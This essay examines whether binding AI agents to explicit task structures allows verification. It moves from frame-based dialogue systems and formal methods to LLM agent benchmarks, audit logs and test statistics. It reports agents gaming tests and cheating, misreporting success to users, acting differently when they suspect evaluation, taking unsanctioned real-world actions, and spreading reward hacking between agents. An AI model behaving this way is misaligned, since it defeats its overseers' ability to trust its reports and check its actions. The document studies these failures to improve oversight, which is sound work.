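# Can restricting AI agents to explicit task structures buy verifiable safety at acceptable cost?

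## What it means to restrict an agent, and what verification can promise

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that does a practical job through conversation, such as booking a table, finding a train or cancelling a flight. Engineers used to build these systems around a written list of everything the system could handle. Newer ones give a large language model access to some software functions and let it work out the steps. They handle a much wider range of requests, but nobody can tell in advance what they will do. Several research groups are now restoring some of the old structure, hoping to prove properties of the resulting systems.

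The written list is the system's ontology. It sets out the tasks, data fields and permitted values that the system can represent. Each data field, such as a departure date or a price range, is called a slot. *MultiWOZ* is a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourist and clerk. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) printed its whole ontology in one table, which covers seven domains, including hotels, trains and taxis, and has 24 slots by their count. A hotel has slots for parking, internet and stars but none for a bath, so a system bound to this ontology cannot record that a guest wants one. Some slots have no list of values. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (2019) gives the example of a taxi's leaving time, which has too many possible values to list.

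During the conversation, the system keeps a task state, an explicit record of what the customer has said, which slots have values, and what is done, blocked or cancelled. At its simplest, this is a set of triples. After "I need a train from Cambridge on Monday", it would contain (train, departure, Cambridge) and (train, day, Monday). A task flow adds order with a graph of steps and conditions that determine which step may come next. Designers of commercial voice systems even required a specified response to every situation a caller could create.

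An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions in a loop. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function outside the model, such as one that cancels a booking with a given number. The model reads the result and chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it runs, from workflows, in which a developer sets the steps in code beforehand. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted.

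Many designs fall in between. A developer can limit the model to certain actions, steer it with a task flow, or add an action gate, a program outside the model that checks each proposed tool call and blocks those that break a rule. The model can also write out a whole plan and submit it to a checker before acting.

### One cancellation, three designs

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and refund it. Under the airline's policy, the agent must first check whether the customer has flown any part of the trip. If so, it must hand the case to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the booking is less than a day old or in business class, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

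With a fixed menu, the customer picks "cancel a booking" and enters the booking number. The program checks whether any of the flights have been flown, and goes on to the cancellation rules and the cancel step only if none have. There is no other path to cancellation, so the program cannot skip this check. The menu also has no option for a customer who wants to know whether moving the date would be cheaper.

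When a task flow guides a language model, the customer can make the request in ordinary words. The model extracts the booking number and the reason, and the flow runs the check and determines whether cancellation may come next. The model can still extract the wrong number, and the flow will then check and cancel the wrong booking, even though it follows the steps in the correct order.

An open-ended agent gets the policy as text, along with a list of tools. It may correctly look up the booking, notice that part of the trip has already been flown, and transfer the customer. It may also see that changing the date would suit the customer better. Or it may call the cancellation function without checking the booking, because the check exists only as a sentence in its instructions.

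The fictional airline, whose policy researchers use often, comes from τ²-bench ("tau-squared-bench"), a test suite for customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from an earlier suite with a new set on phone support. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and its instructions contain the policy, including a warning that the agent must check the rules itself because the cancellation function does not.

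Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic scoring method in the earlier suite, *τ-bench*. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct outcome, and checks that the agent told the customer what it had to. They acknowledged that this method misses some policy violations. An agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit agreement can still earn full marks, because the final database is the same.

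The airline scores need care for other reasons too. When Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations, the simulated customer had made mistakes in 47 of them, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the policy is also ambiguous in places. Basic economy passengers may not change flights, but any passenger may change cabin, so it is unclear whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change the flight. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on gaps like this, and three models averaged 37% on those seven against 51% on the rest. The successor suite, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Cao found no such effect in retail, where the tools reject most forbidden changes. Each airline task is worth two percentage points, so small differences between agents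 probably mean very little.

### Auditable, verifiable, verified

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench and logged every change to the database. In one, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy did not allow, and the agent cancelled anyway. The conversation ended politely, and a language model that graded the transcript passed it, but the log showed the forbidden cancellation.

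Human annotators reviewed 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The model grader passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy document did not help. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the log showed a change when the task called for none. But the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a working airline doesn't have.

Im's set-up is highly auditable, meaning that an outsider can reconstruct what the system did and, with more difficulty, why. Auditability does not stop the cancellation, but it helps with disputes and repairs if somebody examines the right part of the record.

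A verifiable system is one that somebody could prove things about. That takes a description of the system precise enough to reason over, and a specification, which is a machine-checkable statement of what the agent must or must not do. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a framework for checking agents' plans, turned the airline's rule into a formula. Lightly simplified, it reads:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

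Before every cancellation call, a check on the same booking must have confirmed that the customer had not flown any of it. He and colleagues give an example of a plan, written as a graph, that looks up the booking, calculates its age and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old. The plan looks sensible and is verifiable, but it is wrong because it omits the check for flown flights. Their checker rejects it before the agent makes any tool calls.

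In the strict sense, a system is verified once somebody has proved that every possible run of a model of it satisfies a specification. The proof is about that model, and it covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. A proof also does not make a system auditable. If a verified program keeps no log, the proof would do little to help a customer disputing a particular refund.

### Why testing is not enough

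Developers test a system by running it on some cases and observing what happens. Suppose an agent skips the flown check once in every 1,000 conversations. A developer who tests it on 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.999^100 is about 0.905). Over a million real conversations, the same agent would skip the check about 1,000 times.

Repeated trials make a test more demanding. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Newer models do better. Pass^k is much more informative than a single average, but it is still estimated from a sample of the agent's behavior.

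Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, in programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in a huge number of ways. Owicki and Lamport (1982) wrote of "sad experience" with such programs, in which errors could stay hidden despite very careful scrutiny. They concluded that only a rigorous proof could rule out such errors.

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried because it deals with steps, and there are far fewer kinds of step than conversations. For the task flow in the cancellation example, the claim to prove could be "every cancellation so far came after a clear check on the same booking".

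- At the start there are no cancellations, so the claim is true.
- Any step other than cancelling adds no cancellation, so it cannot make the claim false.
- The only way into the cancel step runs through the check, and it opens only on the answer "none flown". If nothing can change the booking number in between, the claim is still true after the cancellation.

So the claim holds after every step of every run, whatever the customer types. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) calls this kind of claim an inductive invariant, meaning that if it is true before a step, it is true afterwards. The argument fails at the third point for the open-ended agent, because that agent can call the cancellation function from anywhere.

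### Safety and liveness

Verification can establish two kinds of property, which Lamport named in the 1970s. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The rule about flown flights is a safety property because it forbids a cancellation without a prior check. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer whose cancellation goes through eventually gets the refund.

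Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. They treat a run as a sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. If a run σ violates a safety property, then there is some point i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies the property. If the property is that a customer eventually gets a refund, for example, the refund could still come however long the customer has waited.

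Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The refund arrives eventually" is liveness, but "the refund arrives within seven business days" is safety, because anyone can see the breach on the eighth day. The difference matters for agents because a gate that can only refuse tool calls can stop an unchecked cancellation but cannot make the agent issue a refund.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. To handle the cancellation correctly, the agent must never cancel without a clear check, which is a safety property, and must eventually either settle the request or pass it to a human, which is a liveness property.

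A guarantee that covers only safety can be very easy to provide. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Similarly, an airline agent that transfers every customer to a human will never cancel a booking wrongly. This is trivial to prove, but the agent helps only the customers who needed a transfer anyway.

### Assurance gained against value lost

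Conformance, the share of runs in which no specification was broken, therefore says little until it stands next to the share of tasks the agent completed. He and colleagues report both. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on the 50 airline tasks with the policy in its instructions and nothing to enforce it. Their percentages work out as follows:

| | No rule broken | A rule broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
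| Task completed | 17 | 7 |
| Task not completed | 15 | 11 |

Conformance here is 64% (32 of 50 tasks), but the agent failed to complete nearly half of those 32. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the safe success rate, which counts only tasks the agent completed correctly and without a breach. Here that rate is 34% (17 of 50).

A restriction can change the results in this table in several ways. Ideally, it turns the seven completed tasks with a breach into clean successes. It could also block those tasks, which would raise conformance but leave the safe success rate unchanged. Or it could refuse correct actions (over-blocking) and reduce the 17 clean successes. The table also omits the hours people spend writing and maintaining specifications, and the requests that never become tasks because nobody put them on the list.

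Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in LLM agents. They found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the original rules while keeping the agent useful. Choosing among these designs therefore means weighing the assurance gained against the value lost. The assurance is defined by which property holds, over which runs, and on what assumptions. The losses include tasks that no longer get done, labour, and help that customers wanted but did not get.

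## How ontology-bound dialogue systems worked and what could be checked

The fixed menu in the cancellation example descends from the design of a travel-planning program that Bobrow, Kaplan and colleagues (1977) presented in *GUS, A Frame-Driven Dialog System*. The program was built around frames, each of which is a form for one kind of task. The flight-booking frame has slots for the two cities and for the dates and times of departure and arrival. Each slot accepts one type of value and has a ready-made question, such as "Where are you going?" Together, the frames make up the system's ontology. Frame-based design was dominant in industry for more than 30 years, according to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

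### One turn of a slot-filling system

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a customer who says, "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday." A frame-based system handles this in five steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words and estimates how confident it is in them.
2. A language-understanding component identifies the domain (air travel) and the intent (show flights), which together determine the frame. It then extracts the slot values. A dictionary converts variants such as "SF" and "San Francisco" into a single permitted value, such as the airport code SFO.
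3. A state tracker adds the new values to the task state.
4. A dialogue manager looks at the task state and chooses what to do next. The simplest ones ask about any slot that is still empty.
5. Once the slots are full, the system queries the database and puts the result into a pre-written sentence.

The first two steps had to handle anything a customer might say. Some engineers wrote the second step by hand as patterns to match, but most systems used a statistical model trained on labelled sentences. This model made mistakes, but unlike an LLM agent, it could only output things that were in the ontology, so the third step always received a known intent and known slots. In commercial systems, ordinary code took over from there, and that code was the part people could read in advance.

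### A banking form in VoiceXML

Many commercial telephone services used VoiceXML, a markup language that appeared in 2000 and describes a call as a set of forms to fill in. Turner (2004), in *Analysing Interactive Voice Services*, uses a telephone bank as an example. Its opening form looks roughly like this:

```
<form id="start">
  <field name="action">
    <prompt> Ask which service the caller needs </prompt>
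    <option>balance</option>
    <option>statement</option>
    <option>close</option>
    <filled> Go to the form for that service </filled>
    <catch event="noinput"> List the services and ask again </catch>
  </field>
  <catch event="nomatch" count="3"> Apologise and hang up </catch>
</form>
```

The caller can check a balance, request a statement or close an account. The recogniser only has to handle a few replies, such as "my balance please", which makes recognition much easier. If the caller says nothing, the system lists the services and asks again. It hangs up after the third answer it can't match. A caller can't use the system to dispute a payment, even if they speak clearly.

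The software that runs a VoiceXML form asks for the first empty field, then checks the form again from the top after each answer. This lets callers give several details at once. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) describes a caller who is asked for the date of a flight and answers with some combination of date, origin, destination and airline. A flowchart of the call would need a branch for each of the 15 possible combinations (2^4 − 1). The form needs only four rules, each of which asks for one field if it is empty.

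The repeated passes also make scripts harder to follow. In a charity hotline that Turner designed as a test case, callers must give the amount in dollars. If someone offers pounds, the script has to erase the amount before asking again, because the next pass would skip a filled field.

### Behaviour that a client could sign off

Pieraccini and Huerta named the rule behind these designs "VUI completeness", where VUI stands for "voice user interface". They wrote that "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." The designers must therefore specify what the system does in every situation that could arise during a call, or at least in every class of situations. A call may end only when the caller completes the task as specified or the system activates a fallback, such as a transfer to an operator.

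The specification was usually a graph of all the dialogue states, with tables detailing each one. The tables gave the exact wording of each prompt and the kinds of answer the system would accept. The conditions for moving to another state could depend on the latest answer, earlier answers, the caller's personal data, or the reply from the company's database. The designers handed the specification to developers, who built the system from it.

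Clients were paying for a system that would talk to their customers, so they wanted to know what it would do. They could approve its behavior in the specification before anyone built it, and both parties could later test the finished product against that specification. Pieraccini and Huerta also argued that, with the speech recognition of the time, tightly guided calls could complete more tasks than free-form ones, whatever callers thought of them.

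Research systems seldom met the rule. Their builders wanted people to speak freely and change the course of the conversation at any point, which created too many combinations of inputs, states and outputs to write out. Some of these systems had no explicit graph and worked out the next step from a description of goals and subgoals. This suited more complex problems, but Pieraccini and Huerta warned that it could be difficult to predict everything such a system might do. They also noted that several groups in the DARPA Communicator programme built systems for the same travel-planning task without agreeing on a complete specification. If the groups had agreed on one, part of the evaluation would simply have been checking that each system complied with it.

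VUI completeness is much weaker than verification. It requires a written specification of what happens in each situation, but the specified behavior may be a bad idea, and the developers may not have built it correctly. The rule also combines Alpern and Schneider's two kinds of property, since never doing anything unspecified is a safety property and reaching one of the two permitted endings is a liveness property. A service that transfers every caller to an operator would satisfy both, because that fallback counts as a permitted ending.

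### What Turner could check

Industry seems not to have formally verified these systems, even though their behaviour was all written down. Tools did catch some mistakes. Pieraccini and Huerta mention that the software for running a call graph could also search it for loops and for nodes that no call could reach. But Turner found no way to check a VoiceXML script formally, and developers had to debug scripts like any other software. VoiceXML was also only loosely defined. For example, it didn't specify which handler would run if two handlers for the same event had overlapping conditions. Turner was apparently the first to specify such services formally.

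Turner drew each service as a diagram and translated it automatically into LOTOS, a formal language for describing the order in which events can happen. This made it possible to prove properties of the service, but full verification was still impractical because events could carry any string of speech and a conversation could loop forever, so the number of states was usually infinite. Standard model checkers, which check whether a property holds in every state of a model, could not handle infinitely many states.

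Turner therefore used partial checks. The first relied on an observer process, which runs in step with the service and halts it when something undesirable happens. To detect endless questioning in the charity hotline, Turner wrote an observer that counts how many times in a row the service gives the same prompt, with a limit of three. This replaces a liveness property (the questions eventually stop) with a safety property (the service never gives the same prompt more than three times in a row).

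A tool then explored the hotline's possible runs to a depth of 15 events, and several runs reached that limit. In one, the caller responds to "Which charity?" first with an invalid key press, then with an invalid event, and finally with a charity that isn't on the list. The service responded reasonably each time, but it could keep asking forever. This violates the liveness half of VUI completeness, and someone reading the design one state at a time could easily miss it.

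Turner also wrote scenario tests, which are short scripts of what a caller does and what the service must or must not do in response. These exposed a more serious fault. One add-on to the hotline asked callers to confirm their donation and, if they said no, cleared the form so they could start again. Because this erased everything they had entered, a second add-on asked whether they really wanted to start over, and submitted the form as it stood if they didn't say yes. With both add-ons in place, a caller in one test refused to confirm a $15 donation to the Red Cross, and the service submitted it anyway.

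This is the same kind of breach as an airline agent's forbidden cancellation, and it happened in a system where people had written every decision by hand. The test caught it in about half a second. But the tests cover only scenarios that somebody thought of. Turner called them a weak form of checking, though reasonably thorough if the scenarios reflect what matters about each feature.

### Counting the states

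A closed ontology removes one of Turner's two sources of infinity, because each slot has a fixed list of values. If a service has four slots and each is empty, filled or confirmed, there are 3^4 = 81 possible task states, which an engineer could review by hand. If the state also records which of ten permitted values a slot holds, each slot can be empty, filled with any of the ten, or confirmed with any of the ten. That makes 21 possibilities per slot and 21^4 = 194,481 task states, which are too many to review by hand, but a computer can check them quickly.

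The smaller model is enough to prove some rules. For example, "Never book until all four slots are confirmed" doesn't mention any slot values, so it can be proved over the model's 81 states. The proof also holds for the real system as long as every step the system can take has a counterpart in the model.

But suppose a caller confirms Boston as the destination and then says, "Actually, make it Austin." The system should mark the slot as filled but unconfirmed, and ask again. If the developer forgot this step, the slot goes straight from "confirmed, Boston" to "confirmed, Austin". The larger model shows this mistake, but in the smaller one the slot is confirmed both before and after the change, so the proof would succeed and the system would book a city that the caller never confirmed. The smaller model also can't express a rule that the two cities must be different.

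Even the larger model leaves things out. Pieraccini and Huerta point out that most commercial systems stored data outside the call graph, so a position in the graph did not fully determine the state. Adding a counter for failed attempts that runs from zero to three would multiply the 194,481 states by four. Adding slots increases the number far more, and the 24 slots in MultiWOZ, with ten values each, would give about 5 × 10^31 task states. Model checkers can avoid visiting states one at a time, but someone still has to decide what the model can safely ignore. That decision is unavoidable for slots with no list of values, such as a taxi's leaving time.

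### Checking the design and checking the run

Shi, Ross and Bateman turned to formal methods because they were interested in robots and vehicles that share control with a person, where mistakes are more dangerous than on a donation line. Their paper *Formalising Control in Robust Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005) used CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a formal language for processes that interact through shared events, to specify and verify how a dialogue manager chooses its next step. They also built a toolkit for this. Bateman and Shi took a similar approach to service robots in *Developing Human-Robot Dialogue Management Formally*, and argued that it makes the dialogue model clearer. In the five-step example, this kind of proof would cover the fourth step but not the speech recogniser.

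*A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) applies model checking to ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that keeps track of context has too many branches to test them all. It provides templates for drawing a conversation in UPPAAL, an established model checker, so that developers can find flaws before they write any code. A few developers evaluated the method and found it useful for prototyping and refining requirements, but their evaluation doesn't show how many faults it would prevent in a working chatbot. Hwerbi (2020), in *Ontology-Based Chatbot for Disaster Management*, had already used UPPAAL to validate the state machine behind a Covid-19 information service.

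A model checker examines a chatbot's design, but the finished chatbot may behave differently. Runtime verification checks the chatbot itself as it runs, though it covers only the conversations that take place. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, applied it to chatbots made with Rasa and Dialogflow, two popular tools for building chatbots around a list of intents. They knew of no earlier runtime verification of conversations between people and chatbots, apart from their own group's work, so even this fairly light form of checking reached chatbots late.

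In one example, a chatbot helps a user lay out a simulated factory floor by adding and removing robots and other objects. A monitor outside the chatbot checks each intent the chatbot recognises and each action it chooses against a set of rules. One rule forbids placing an object in an occupied position, so whether the user may add a robot at position (3, 5) depends on the whole conversation so far. Another rule allows a request such as "Add a robot on the left of Robot3" only if Robot3 is already on the floor.

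In the Dialogflow version, a new component sends each event to the monitor before acting on it, so the monitor can prevent a forbidden action. The Rasa version is simpler to install, at about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration, but its monitor can respond only after the chatbot has carried out the action. Gatti and colleagues accepted this to keep the design simple, since the chatbot can still try to recover. That is fine for a simulated robot, but much less so for a real robot or a chatbot that issues refunds.

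The monitors added no noticeable delay in a 12-message test conversation. However, the published rule about occupied positions doesn't account for removing objects. A monitor enforcing this rule literally would wrongly stop a user from placing a robot in a spot they had just cleared. The test conversation includes six removals, but it would not have exposed this problem because the user never puts anything back in a cleared spot.

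### A correct step from a wrong state

All of these checks begin after the system has turned the user's words into intents and slots. If a caller says "Boston" and the recogniser returns "Austin", the system can follow its specification at every step and still book the wrong flight. No rule about the task state can detect this error, because the task state doesn't include what the caller meant.

A short list of permitted answers makes such errors less common, but it can also cause them. Turner explains that the recogniser picks the permitted answer that best matches the caller's speech. If a caller asks for a city that isn't on the list, the system may choose one that sounds similar.

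The main defence was to ask callers for confirmation. Pieraccini and Huerta give the example of a system that asks whether it heard "Austin" correctly and accepts little besides "yes" and "no". They explain that callers would become extremely frustrated if the system got this answer wrong as well. But confirming everything is slow and awkward, so some systems vary their response with the recogniser's confidence. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds, α < β < γ:

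| Confidence | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Below α | Reject the answer and say so |
| From α to β | Ask the caller to confirm it |
| From β to γ | Repeat it in passing in the next question |
| γ or above | Accept it without confirmation |

A mistake in the bottom row goes straight into the task state. RV4Chatbot has a similar weakness. One of its rules requires the chatbot to be more than 60% confident in its reading of each message, so the rule catches a misreading only when the chatbot's confidence is 60% or lower. Gatti and colleagues say they check whether the messages in a conversation are consistent, not whether the chatbot classified each one correctly.

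As a hypothetical example, if the recogniser gets each slot right 95% of the time and errors are independent, about 19% of calls with four slots will contain at least one wrong value (1 − 0.95^4). If the system then confirms every slot, callers always notice mistakes, and the system mishears "no" as "yes" 1% of the time, that share falls to about 0.2%. These assumptions are optimistic for real callers. Jurafsky and Martin report that corrections are harder to recognise than ordinary speech, because frustrated people talk louder and exaggerate their words.

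A designer could prove that a system makes bookings only for cities it has recorded as confirmed. How often those were the cities the caller wanted would still depend on the system's error rates.

### Why industry kept its hand-written rules

Writing out every situation by hand was slow and prone to error, and by around 2000 researchers were trying to learn the dialogue manager's decisions from data. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, assessed whether this was ready for commercial use. In reinforcement learning, the developer assigns rewards, typically a small penalty for each turn and a large reward or penalty when the call succeeds or fails. An algorithm then looks for a policy, which specifies an action for each state, that maximises the expected total reward:

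E[ Σ γ^t R_t ]

R_t is the reward at turn t. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less and is unrelated to the confidence threshold above.

A policy learned this way can conflict with a signed specification. Suppose the system loses one point per turn, gains 20 for a successful call and loses 20 for a failed one. If there is a 5% chance that it misheard the destination, confirming gains about 0.05 × 40 = 2 points and loses one for the extra turn, ignoring the discount, so the best policy is to confirm. If a better recogniser then cuts the error rate to 2%, confirming gains only 0.8 points, less than the one-point penalty, and a newly learned policy would stop doing it. That may be right on average, but the system would no longer follow the rule the client had approved, "always confirm the destination".

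Paek raised several objections of this kind. Developers almost always set the rewards by intuition, although the system's behaviour is very sensitive to them. When a client reports a particular problem, such as an odd response several turns into a call, the developer of a hand-written system can find the relevant condition and change it. With a learned policy, the developer might have to adjust the rewards, the states or the whole objective, because everything is interwoven. If developers discover after launch that the system needs to track another variable, they have to retrain the entire policy.

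The evidence for learned policies was also weaker than it looked. Researchers often trained a policy on a simulated caller and then tested it on the same simulation, which Paek described as "essentially cheating". Paek still thought reinforcement learning offered the best hope of automating dialogue management, and that developers could already use it to get a first draft, but answered "Probably not" to the question of whether it was ready for practical deployment.

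*Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008) examines the question from industry's point of view. In a seminar presentation on the paper, Vaht describes the central problem as a trade-off between control and automation. Developers had to guarantee voice user interface (VUI) completeness to their customers, so they needed to know how to control and modify the system. The suggested compromise was to leave the overall flow to developers and use learning for smaller choices, such as which of several prompts works best. Another way to divide the work is to use action masks, which remove forbidden actions before a learned policy chooses.

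*From research to industry*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, reports that developers continued to favour simple systems they could read and maintain, even though learned ones had halved the number of failed dialogues. If that figure holds up outside research settings, this preference for control and predictability left many callers with failed calls that a learned system could have avoided.

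A learned policy over 81 states is a table with 81 rows, which a program could check against a rule as easily as it could check a hand-written flow. Checking is harder when the policy acts on probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the caller said Boston and a 30% chance of Austin, because there are infinitely many such combinations and nobody can list them all. Many researchers preferred acting on probabilities because it copes better with misheard speech. Even with the 81-row table, a developer who changed one row to satisfy a client would lose the algorithm's assurance that the policy was the best one for the data.

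## What can and cannot be checked in an open-ended language model agent

An open-ended agent has neither a call graph nor a table of states for anyone to check. It has a short program that runs a loop around a language model, and each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. The program sends the model the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the full history of messages, tool calls and results.
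2. The model outputs either text for the customer or a tool call.
3. The program shows the text to the customer and waits for a reply, or runs the function that the tool call names.
4. The program adds the output and the reply or result to the history, then starts again.

In the cancellation example, the result of the booking lookup is added to the history, and the model's next output could be a transfer to a human, a question or a cancellation.

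A reviewer can check some limits on the agent before it runs. If no tool issues refunds, for example, the agent cannot issue one. But the loop accepts any tool call on any pass, so a graph of what it permits would have an arrow from every tool to every other tool. The airline's policy removes none of those arrows, because it is text in the first step and its effect depends on how the model responds to it. Those responses depend on the whole history, and there are too many possible histories to check one by one. A single 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^80 possible versions, most of them nonsense.

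Written rules change agents' behaviour, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule against it to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and for four models the added instructions sometimes increased cheating.

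Small changes in wording can greatly change what an agent does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game was a test of "your ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The sample is tiny, but a developer could not have learned either result by reading the instructions.

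### What a log settles

A good log shows which tool calls ran, in what order, with which arguments and results. This is enough to establish whether the agent cancelled a booking and whether it checked the flights first. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Applied to the airline, they look like this:

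| Condition | Auditor's question | What the airline's log needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The arguments and result of each call, as well as the function name |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and human approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the rule refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A link from the call back to whoever started or delegated the job |
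| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against unnoticed changes |

If the log shows that the agent ran the check on flown flights but doesn't include the answer, an auditor cannot tell whether the cancellation complied, no matter how many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if every relevant record lacks a field that a rule needs, the verdict is undecidable. This is a good reason to write the rules before designing the log, though they call the result "not a deep" one.

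Keeping a sound record seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that intercepts each tool call, applies a policy and signs the record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Few systems do this, though, and only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against tampering.

Somebody also has to search the log, and a search can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

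Even a complete log of an agent's actions doesn't show why the model chose each one. Suppose an upset customer asks to cancel a booking, and the agent looks it up, finds that a flight has already been flown, and transfers the customer to a human. The agent may have applied a rule that such requests go to a human, or it may transfer anyone who is upset. The log would be identical in both cases, but the second agent might cancel the same kind of booking for a calm customer.

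### Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Recent evidence on whether this text explains their actions is mixed and mostly indirect.

An agent's reasoning is sometimes more accurate than what it tells the user. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user that it had converted the tests. An auditor who could read the reasoning could have caught this immediately.

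The written reasoning can also omit something that affected the choice. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, a judge model linked a concrete choice Mythos made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. Such signs need not appear in the written reasoning, but the 43% includes cases where they did, and the judge can make mistakes, so the figure does not estimate how often models omit their real reasons.

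A more direct way to find out what influences a model is to change one thing and rerun it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment, but it gives evidence about a cause without relying on the model's own account. peralice had reason to distrust that account because Fable 5.2 had described some of its solutions with numbers that didn't match its code, which at first made the grader's correct verdicts look like errors.

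Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated is not much more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. In a separate set of 43 runs, the institute found nine in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers could count those runs, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes them as unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. More than two months later, Anthropic published a separate investigation into what the behaviour revealed about the model, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

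### What a clean test record supports

If reasons are hard to establish, a developer can still count failures. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

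If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A developer would need about three million runs without a failure to support the claim that the rate is below one in a million.

The bound holds only for the mix of situations in the test. If customers who have already flown part of their trip make up 1% of the test conversations, only 30 of the 3,000 runs involve one. For those customers, the clean record supports only an upper bound of about 10%.

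The 3/n bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and model graders can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. This works in a benchmark, but the loopholes in a real system are not planted, so there is no ready-made program to detect their use.

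Runs may not be independent either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So 3,000 clean runs by isolated agents would be weak evidence of how the same agents behave once they can read one another's work.

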